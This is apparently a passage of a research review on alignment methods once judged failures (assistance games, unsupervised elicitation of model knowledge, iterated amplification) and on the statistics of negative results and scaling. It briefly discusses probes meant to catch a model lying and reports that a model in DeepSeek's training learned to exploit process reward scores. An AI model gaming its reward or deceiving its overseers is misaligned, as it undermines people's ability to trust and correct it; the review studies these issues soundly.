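### Assistance games

RLHF rewards a model for approval, which labellers can give for the wrong reasons. In an *assistance game*, the assistant instead gets the same reward as the person, but has to work out what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined such a game between a human and a robot. Both receive

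R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ describes the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches.

In one of their examples, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that the human clearly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. Good play therefore includes teaching, and methods that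 assume the human is doing the task in the best way for someone working alone would misread it.

Computing good play is the hard part. General cooperative games in which each player has private information are complete for NEXP, the class that debate with cross-examination can reach in theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game reduces to planning by a single agent with incomplete information, which is much easier, but warned that it "may still be very challenging". The planner had to choose a rule giving the human's action for every possible goal. With five actions and 20 goals, there are 5²⁰ such rules, or about 95 trillion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Because the human knows everything relevant, their planner could work out the human's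 action for each goal separately. The robot still had to track every goal, and experiments stayed small.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had "largely dismissed" assistance games in complex settings because planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed intractable and because the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. Neither reason came from the failure of a large experiment. Some alignment researchers also doubted that assistance games fit deep learning, which selects a program by its outputs. Designers therefore cannot simply specify that the program should reason by keeping track of what a person might want.

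Laidlaw and colleagues built a test in the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20 goals. The team first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in both summarisation experiments. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but contributed nothing when it couldn't. After three rounds of changes, it still built only 7% of the house without the plan. The team thinks this is because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it first learns to place none.

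The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the person's goal from choosing how to help. It adapts AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by planning ahead. A network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. In a separate study, real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

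If the team had stopped at PPO, it would have had a negative result, despite careful tuning, that seemed to confirm the general opinion. The method worked because the team changed the algorithm and trained the assistant with a more realistic simulated person, based partly on recordings of people building houses, not because it used a larger network. However, the team compared AssistanceZero with imitation rather than RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, the method they were supposed to replace.

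It also left open whether they work for assistants that people talk to. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) points out that the standard game assumes one fixed goal from a known list, whereas a shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". In the paper's version, a language model proposes, ranks and discards goals as the conversation goes on. The paper does not claim that the model plays the game optimally.

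Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the framework to the choice between asking a question and acting. Their program lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. For example, suppose a correct action is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question that settles the matter carries a penalty of 0.1. An assistant that is 60% sure should ask, because asking first is worth 0.9 and acting immediately is worth 0.6 on average, but one that is 95% sure should act. On a test of household tasks, the program satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model.

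The users in that test were language models. The program looks only a step or two ahead because, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note, existing solvers cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) advances the theory with efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn near-optimal play over repeated interactions. All of this work keeps the essential part of the 2016 proposal, an assistant that is uncertain about a goal it shares with the person.

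### Finding what a model knows without labels

An assistant can learn a person's goal by watching or asking. It is harder to supervise a model on questions whose answers the person doesn't know. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for the answers in the model's activations. It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). A simple classifier, or *probe*, reads the activations for each version and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the statement is true. Nobody supplies correct answers. Training minimises

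(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to give wrong answers, so it looked promising for detecting outputs that conflict with what a model internally represents as true.

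The next year Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that CCS and similar methods "do not discover knowledge" but find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent. Part of their argument is a short proof. Let h(q) be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is

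(h(q) − h(q))² = 0

and the second is also zero, because one of the two outputs is always 0. A banana detector therefore gets a perfect score.

The proof shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee that a probe detects truth. It doesn't show that training will find the banana detector, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added "banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "shed" to the other half, the probes tended to separate the two words instead of positive and negative reviews. When the text included a fictional character's opinion, probes often detected that opinion. This evidence supported their conclusion that existing methods were insufficient. They also hypothesized that later unsupervised methods would have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from other things, such as the beliefs of a character it is imitating.

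In 2025 Burns was one of the researchers behind a much more successful attempt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which ignores activations and uses the model's own predictions. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose four solutions to maths problems are labelled. If the labels are correct and the model predicts each one from the other three with 90% confidence, P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels are random and the model can only guess, P(D) is 4 × ln 0.5, or −2.77. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, but I(D) penalises it, because two different answers to the same problem cannot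 both be right.

The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps some that lower it, mostly early on. The team then trains the model on the resulting labels.

ICM worked as well as training on the correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, and it beat training on crowd workers' labels in judging helpfulness and harmlessness. It was 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, compared with 60% for people. The team also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

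ICM worked better with a stronger model. On the truthfulness test, it fell somewhat short of correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues described the 2022 experiments as "simple toy settings".

They did not refute Farquhar's objection, though. When they built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing about poetry would lead a model to that rule. ICM finds a concept that comes naturally to the model, and succeeds when this is the concept the researchers want. The check for contradictions gives some protection against distractions. If "banana" appears with every answer to a question, labelling by that word would mark contradictory answers as true. But the check cannot exclude a distraction that differs between the answers, such as their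 length.

Early in 2026, Callum Canavan and colleagues tested methods of this kind under less favorable conditions. Some of their datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth, some had far more examples of one label than the other, and some included questions without a well-defined answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Real problems beyond human expertise could easily have all three properties, and nobody would have the answers needed to tell that a method had failed.

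*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods often work. It treats ICM, debate and some other forms of self-improvement as ways to find the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide for this purpose because it has learned from so much data. But a coherent set of answers can still be wrong if the data contain a widespread error.

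Like CCS, ICM relies on the idea that correct answers are consistent with each other, but it drops the probe that was meant to read a model's knowledge separately from what the model says. ICM offers a better way to train models without labels, but without the probe it does not revive CCS as a way to catch a lying model.

### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

*Iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, tries to make the human supervisor stronger, whereas ICM removes the supervisor. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of a model, and combines the answers. This team is more capable than one copy but slow, so training teaches the model to give the team's answer directly. The person then works with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats. If every question splits into four, then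 after five rounds a single answer replaces a tree of questions with 4⁵, or 1,024, at the bottom.

Amplification depends on *factored cognition*, the assumption that people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, each of which someone can solve without seeing the rest. Language models were too weak to test this in 2018, so Christiano and colleagues used simple computational problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and had a short program, rather than a person, split them up. The model learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers, though more slowly than a model trained on those answers. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that language models were still "unlikely to be ready" for amplification or debate in full generality.

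Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, therefore tested factored cognition with people, much as OpenAI was doing with debate. In one experiment, programmers worked on a hard problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. In another, which Ought described in January 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and never the review. They caught some of the bad arguments, but disagreed so often about individual steps that Ought called the method "brittle in its current form", even for short arguments.

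Simple arithmetic shows why disagreement does so much damage. If a judge correctly accepts a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with seven sound steps passes only

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

of the time. Several judges per step would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if the step is confusing without its context. Ought expected larger trees, other kinds of evidence and better instructions to improve the results, so its verdict covered one implementation.

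John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was much harsher in a 2022 post that he called a rant. He argued that splitting up problems works badly in general, citing Ought's experiments and the difficulty of coordinating large organisations. The evidence from organisations is relevant because their staff have far more than ten minutes to work on a problem. But people working in short shifts are a poor substitute for copies of a model that can read a long record in seconds and take part in thousands of attempts. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence against factored cognition with models than with people.

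The best-known success came in 2021, when Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which averaged more than 100,000 words. The model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Labellers could judge each step from the passage or summaries it was based on, without reading the book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries as highly as an average human-written one. The experiment showed that people can train a model on a task they don't have time to check as a whole. But it tested little of factored cognition, because the program split every book by length, and splitting up a proof or a research plan takes much more ingenuity than splitting up a book to summarise it.

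Ought later returned to the idea with language models. In 2023 it reported that breaking a task into steps, and repeatedly fixing the step that failed, raised accuracy at describing the placebo in medical trials from 25% to 65%. By 2025, companies were routinely building agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 agent directing several Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90% on its internal research test. The gain required a lot of computation, and Anthropic found that the amount of text the agents processed explained most of the variation in performance on a related test of web research.

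These systems show that models can usefully divide up work, which was in doubt in 2018. They are weak evidence for amplification as a safety method. Amplification requires a person, or a model the person already trusts, to direct how the work is divided. It also requires training that preserves this trust from one round to the next. A team of agents can be very capable without either. No one has prominently demonstrated the full cycle on open-ended questions, and much of the theoretical interest has moved to debate.

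### Which methods came back

| Method | Negative verdict | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for summaries | Ziegler and colleagues: "mixed" results, because of poor labels | Labellers, batches, starting point and model size | Full revival |
| Assistance games | General opinion, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it: intractable in complex settings | An algorithm that separates prediction from action, and a better model of the person | Full revival in Minecraft, with early results in language |
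| Contrast-consistent search | Farquhar and colleagues: finds prominent features, not knowledge | A different algorithm and stronger models | Revival of the aim |
| Iterated amplification | Ought: "brittle in its current form"; Wentworth: splitting up problems works badly in general | Models that can divide up tasks | No clear revival |

"Judged a failure" overstates what happened to RLHF. The researchers who got the disappointing result explained it and fixed the problem within a year, so the field had little time to form an opinion. The phrase is also too strong for assistance games, which researchers set aside as impractical before anyone had tried them at a realistic size. It fits Wentworth's view of amplification but not Ought's.

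Contrast-consistent search best fits the description "judged a failure", because a research team stated plainly that it did not do what its inventors had hoped. The team had a proof and several experiments designed to expose the specific fault, the strongest evidence for any of the four negative verdicts. Three years later, the original probe has not been revived.

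## How much searching a negative result needs

Farquhar's team supported its negative verdict on contrast-consistent search with a proof, but most such verdicts rest only on failed attempts. How strongly those failures count as evidence against a method depends mainly on how rare its working versions are and how much the attempts differed from one another.

### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose a fraction q of the configurations that a team might try would work, where a configuration is one complete choice of design and settings. If the team picks n of them at random, the chance that all of them fail is

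(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 5%, ten tries all fail 60% of the time, even though the method can work. The team needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. For other small values of q, the number needed is roughly 3/q.

Failures should also lower the team's confidence that the method can work at all. If the team gave this a probability p beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the probability after n failures at

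p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

With p = 30% and q = 5%, ten failures leave

0.3 × 0.599 / (0.3 × 0.599 + 0.7) ≈ 20%

and 60 failures leave about 2%. Other values of q give very different answers.

| Share of configurations that would work | Tries for a 95% chance of success | Belief after 10 failures | Belief after 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 28% | 19% |
| 5% | 59 | 20% | 2% |
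| 20% | 14 | 4% | Almost 0 |

Nobody knows q in advance. A team that initially gives the method a 30% chance of working and considers the three rows equally likely should still give it about 8% after 60 failures. Nearly all of that 8% comes from the possibility that one configuration in a hundred works. A long failed search is therefore better evidence that a method is fragile than that it cannot work, though fragility may be reason enough for an engineer to choose something else.

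Researchers usually start from an informed guess, and a good one can replace a lot of searching. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examined language models that recommend settings for other machine-learning programs. Their apparent advantage came from the default configuration they started with. Ordinary search from the same default caught up within a few tries and then did better. Years of use have improved the defaults for established methods. A new method has no such defaults, so its first ten failures are weaker evidence against it than they would be against an established method.

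### Recognising a success

The formula assumes that the team always notices a working configuration when it tries one. If its experiment detects one only 80% of the time, a q of 5% is effectively 4%, and the team needs 74 tries instead of 59.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested each entry with repeated searches. Entrants submitted training algorithms along with the ranges of settings to search. For each task, the organisers ran five separate searches of five tries each, and an algorithm passed if at least three searches reached the target. On one image-recognition task only one algorithm passed, but three others reached the target at least once and fell just short the rest of the time. A single search could easily have given the wrong impression of any of these three, one of which won its category overall.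 Scoring one entry this way took about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

In experiments with judges, detection depends mostly on the number of judgements. *Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To compare two formats with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed for each format is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

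where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. Telling 74% from 84%, the accuracies in the 2023 New York University study, takes about 256 judgements per format. Telling 74% from 76% takes about 7,350. The study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gives it a power of only about 46% if the true gap is ten points. It was somewhat lucky to reach significance, and studies with low power that do so tend to overestimate the effect.

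The formula also treats every judgement as independent, but some judges are better than others. Suppose 20 judges make 25 judgements each, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The 500 judgements then carry as much information as

500 / (1 + 24 × 0.05) ≈ 227

independent ones.

A team with a limited budget has to choose between testing a few designs thoroughly and testing more designs with less data on each. After its null results in 2022, the New York University group planned a "fail-fast" search of many settings, and the arithmetic partly supports that plan. Suppose the group can pay for about 10,000 judgements, and one format in 20 raises accuracy from 74% to 84%. Testing 20 formats at 80% power gives a 56% chance of finding a good one. Testing 40 formats with half as many judgements each reduces the power to 51% but raises the chance of finding a good one to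 64%.

The drawback is more false alarms. If all 40 formats were useless, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would appear to help, so the group would have to test any winner again. The retest needs new questions because reusing the old ones risks overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the particular test data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that 30 tries were enough for every model to overfit, and that on four of five datasets this could change how the models ranked. A fail-fast search is also a poor basis for rejecting any single format, because a test with 51% power misses a good format about half of the time.

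### No significant difference and no useful difference

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a method has no useful effect. Showing that requires *equivalence testing*. Researchers first choose the smallest improvement that would matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the real difference lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) If they only want to rule out a useful gain, they can just check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

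The three imaginary experiments below compare judges with and without a debate, and assume that a gain of less than five percentage points isn't worth the trouble.

| Judgements per format | Accuracy without and with debate | 90% interval for the gain | Significant difference? | Rules out a useful gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% and 75% | −10 to +10 points | No | No |
| 1,300 | 75% and 75% | −3 to +3 points | No | Yes |
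| 10,000 | 74% and 76% | +1 to +3 points | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment found identical accuracies but doesn't rule out a gain of nearly ten points. The third found a real benefit, which would count as a positive result by the usual standard, but it is too small to matter to anybody deciding whether to use debate.

This also applies to the two-turn study of 2022, where judges did slightly worse with debate than without it. The difference was not significant, but whether the result justifies calling debate unhelpful, even for that one task, depends on how large a gain the confidence interval allows.

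Medicine has conventions for choosing the margin. For most generic drugs, regulators require the 90% confidence interval for the amount absorbed to lie between 80% and 125% of the original drug's. AI research has nothing similar, and the right margin depends on the use. A two-point gain may be worth having in training, where small improvements accumulate, but not if each judgement takes an hour of an expert's time. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can easily pick one that gives the answer they prefer.

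### What studies of tuning effort found

Machine-learning researchers have studied the effects of searching too little mainly by retuning hyperparameters. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that choosing hyperparameters at random usually works better than searching a regular grid. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, nine tries on a three-by-three grid cover only three of its values, while nine random tries cover nine.

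By 2017, several newer language model designs seemed to have overtaken the 20-year-old long short-term memory network (LSTM). In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave the LSTM and two of its rivals the same automatic tuning. The table shows their perplexity on a standard collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. All the models had 24 to 28 million weights.

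| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Retuning moved the LSTM, the oldest design, from last to first. It improved by more than ten times the gap of 1.0 that Melis and colleagues judged large enough to be reliable. They thought the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more heavily than anyone had tuned the LSTM. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a similar result with a plain LSTM. Transformers soon replaced LSTMs in language modelling, but the earlier conclusion that these particular rivals were better than the LSTM was still wrong.

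Melis and colleagues' search took about 1,500 tries. They estimated that a simple grid would have needed nearly 8,000, but testing every combination of five values for each of six settings would take 5⁶, or 15,625. Few teams could train a large model even 1,500 times.

Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the best result a reader should expect from each number of tries. If F(v) is the chance that one random try scores v or less, the chance that the best of n tries does so is

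F(v)ⁿ

This is the search formula again. If v is the highest score that still counts as a failure, F(v) equals 1 − q.

"Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) compared a simple classifier with a neural network at rating the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier had higher expected accuracy when fewer than ten hyperparameter settings were tried for each model, but the network did better with larger budgets. A team that stopped after five tries would have reported a negative result for the network. The paper also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% gave the ranges searched.

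Even these curves can mislead when they rest on few tries. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 tries from the same set of experiments. One sample suggested an LSTM would eventually beat a simpler network at classifying news stories, and the other suggested it never would. The paper develops confidence bands for the whole curve, which show when there is too little data to decide.

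Newer work treats the search procedure as part of the method. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested AdamW, the most common rule for adjusting a network's weights, with a narrow range of settings and a broad range that contained it. With 20 tries from each, the narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks because more of its settings were good. On one image task, the typical error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. Readers can therefore learn little from the number of tries unless the paper also gives the ranges.

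Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that poor tuning was still common. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. None of the ten alternatives they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

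Copying settings from an established method can also make a new one look worse than it is. One of the rules, Lion, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so a team that tested Lion with AdamW's value would have underrated it. A parallel study ranked some of the same rules differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to differences in the number of examples processed per step and in how learning rates were tuned.

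Recent research may also let teams estimate what more tuning would achieve. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) reports that the best scores from random search follow a predictable pattern close to the best settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a version that also allows for noise. It estimates the best attainable score, how tightly results cluster near it, how many settings matter, and how much the random starting point affects the result. If the estimated best score is below the baseline, more tuning of that design is probably pointless. Such an estimate is much better evidence than a count of failures, but it applies only to the settings and ranges the team searched.

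### When every attempt shares the same flaw

The weakest assumption in the search formula is that each try has an independent chance of success. Sometimes one fixed choice makes every try fail. Dahl and colleagues added extra normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, to a 200-layer image network. Nesterov momentum, an older training rule, then failed at every learning rate they tried, while AdamW still worked, with an error of 27.2%. When they also capped the size of the training signal, a common technique called gradient clipping, Nesterov momentum reached an error of 20.9%. Without clipping, trying hundreds more learning rates would probably have made no difference, and Nesterov momentum would have seemed unsuited to this network.

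Widrow's group had the same problem in the 1960s, when it varied its training procedure for years but mostly kept the hard threshold. A team would also have this problem if it kept adjusting the learning rate in debate training without limiting the length of critiques.

It therefore matters whether 60 tries are 60 designs or one design with 60 settings. Suppose that 5% of designs can work, and that half of the settings work in those designs. Sixty settings of one randomly chosen design have about a 5% chance of including a success. One setting of each of 60 designs has a chance of

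1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 78%

Testing a new design usually takes much more work than testing a new setting, so few teams can try many designs. But most teams could spend less effort on very fine adjustments to the learning rate and more on a second or third design.

All the designs may still share a fault, such as a bug in the common code, a bad dataset or a judge that can't follow the arguments. Take the earlier example, with a prior of 30% and a q of 5%, and add a 20% chance that some shared fault would make every try fail even if the method works. After 60 failures, the team should still give the method about 9%, not 2%. However many more failures it collects, the figure will never fall below

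0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

The team can get past this limit only by changing what the attempts have in common or by showing that it isn't at fault. They can show that it isn't at fault with a *positive control*, a test case where success is known to be possible. For debate, the team could give one debater a short, decisive piece of evidence and check that the judge's accuracy rises. If passing this test reduced the chance of a shared fault to 2%, the same 60 failures would leave about a 3% chance that the method works.

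*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (Woods, 2018) divides the choices in a machine-learning experiment into the target (the exact problem and the measure of success), the data and the algorithm. Academic researchers mostly vary the algorithm because they depend on public datasets with fixed targets. A method can therefore fail in dozens of papers that all use the same dataset. The New York University studies of 2022 had a similar limit, since both let the judge search the story.

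### DeepSeek's list of failed attempts

Companies rarely publish the approaches they abandoned, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described two that had not worked in its 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*. The report covers a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The training that worked relied on checking final answers.

The first was a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning. The team found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct. Labels from models might be unreliable, and people couldn't label enough steps. The model in training also learned to exploit the scores. Process reward models were still useful for choosing among finished answers, but in DeepSeek's experiments the benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

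The team also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaZero. The program split an answer into parts and explored different ways to continue, guided by a second model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so the team limited how far the search could extend each branch, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The guiding model was also hard to train well enough for the system to keep improving.

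DeepSeek wrote that these failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable" of producing good reasoning models, which rightly limits the verdict to the implementations it tried. Other researchers returned to tree search in *DeepSearch* (2025), which built a modified version into reinforcement learning. This version compares unfinished branches across the whole tree to decide where to continue.

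DeepSeek's account of the two failures gives no scores, model sizes, ranges of settings or number of tries. A reader can't tell whether the team gave up on tree search after a few attempts or hundreds, so they can't judge how strongly the failure counts against the method. Its explanations for the failures are plausible, but the report describes no experiment that tests them, such as a run with a better guiding model.

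The report is less careful about another failure. In early experiments, reinforcement learning did not improve models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights on a mathematics competition, while larger models improved a lot. DeepSeek concluded that success depends heavily on a model's capacity and advised others to use sufficiently large models. But the report also describes training a different 7-billion-weight model, specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. The early failures therefore don't rule out the method for all models of that size, because the choice of starting model also mattered.

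### What a negative paper should disclose

The checklist from Dodge, Card and colleagues covers the number of tries, the ranges of settings and how the researchers chose among them. A paper reporting that a method failed should include these and a few other things:

- whether the claim covers one implementation, everything the team tried, or every implementation at today's scale
- the part of the method that its proponents expect to make it succeed, and whether every version included it
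- every design the team tried, including abandoned pilots, counted separately from changes of settings
- the ranges, number of tries and full set of scores for each design, and the same for the baseline
- the result of a positive control
- the smallest improvement that would have mattered, chosen in advance, and a confidence interval for the improvement observed
- what stayed the same in every attempt

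Most of this takes only an extra page, because the team already has the records. The positive control and a large enough sample are expensive, but a team that can't afford them can still publish a narrower claim. The last item costs almost nothing and is probably the most useful to the next team, which can start by changing something on that list.

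## Whether a stronger model would change the result

A thorough search over settings shows what a method can do with a team's current models, but not what it would do with a stronger one. Researchers can therefore keep hoping that the method "will work at scale" after any number of failures, but they can partly test that hope before the stronger model exists.

### Where two trends cross

One test is to run the method and the baseline at several scales and compare the trends. Loss often falls as a power of C, the amount of computation used in training, so each tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by the same percentage. If the method's loss is a·C^(−α) and the baseline's is b·C^(−β), the two are equal at

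C* = (a/b)^(1/(α−β))

A method that starts behind catches up only if its loss falls faster, which means that α is greater than β.

Suppose the method's loss is 4·C^(−0.3) and the baseline's is C^(−0.1), where C is compute. At C = 100 the method is clearly worse, with a loss of 1.0 against the baseline's 0.63. The two losses are equal at C = 4^(1/0.2) = 4⁵ = 1,024, and at C = 10,000 the method is better, with a loss of 0.25 against 0.40.

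Small errors in the exponents can move the predicted crossing a long way. The middle column of the table varies the gap between the exponents while holding a and b fixed. The last column instead holds the losses at C = 100 fixed, which is fairer if the team has measured them.

| Gap between exponents (α − β) | Crossing with a and b fixed | Crossing with the losses at C = 100 fixed |
|---|---|---|
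| 0.25 | 256 | about 640 |
| 0.20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.15 | about 10,300 | about 2,200 |
| 0.10 | about 1 million | about 10,500 |
| 0.05 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 million |

Real curves behave the same way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. After they subtracted the *irreducible loss*, the error that remains however good the model is because text is partly unpredictable, the loss fell as 39.7·C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and 86.2·C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is computation in arithmetic operations. The two curves cross at around 10¹³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the smallest amount used in the fit, so transformers were ahead throughout the fitted range, but their lead grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss,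 and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that this switch and later improvements had together made training 3,360 times as efficient. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and held the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

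Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Such methods are probably uncommon, because most of the other changes they tested gave about the same advantage at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports that constant improvements are more common than improvements in the exponent. If two methods have the same exponent, one whose loss is 20% higher stays 20% higher at every scale. A prediction that scale will make a weaker method win should therefore rest on evidence that the method has a better exponent.

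Poor tuning can hide the trend across model sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came close to the best possible loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Small models therefore need more tuning, but people often tune them less because the runs seem unimportant. No trend was visible with 4 configurations per size, and the fitted trend was accurate only with 256.

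Predictions also depend on the assumed irreducible loss. The same paper compared transformers that rescale their signals before each processing step ("pre-norm") with ones that do so afterwards ("post-norm"). Pre-norm did better at the sizes tested. In the fitted curves, post-norm eventually overtakes it if each design can have its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stays ahead if both share one. The data aren't enough to determine which assumption is right, so a predicted crossing far beyond the largest model tested is little better than a guess.

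### Scores that hide progress

When every small model scores zero, their scores don't help predict whether a larger model would succeed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability as models get larger. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵.

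| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

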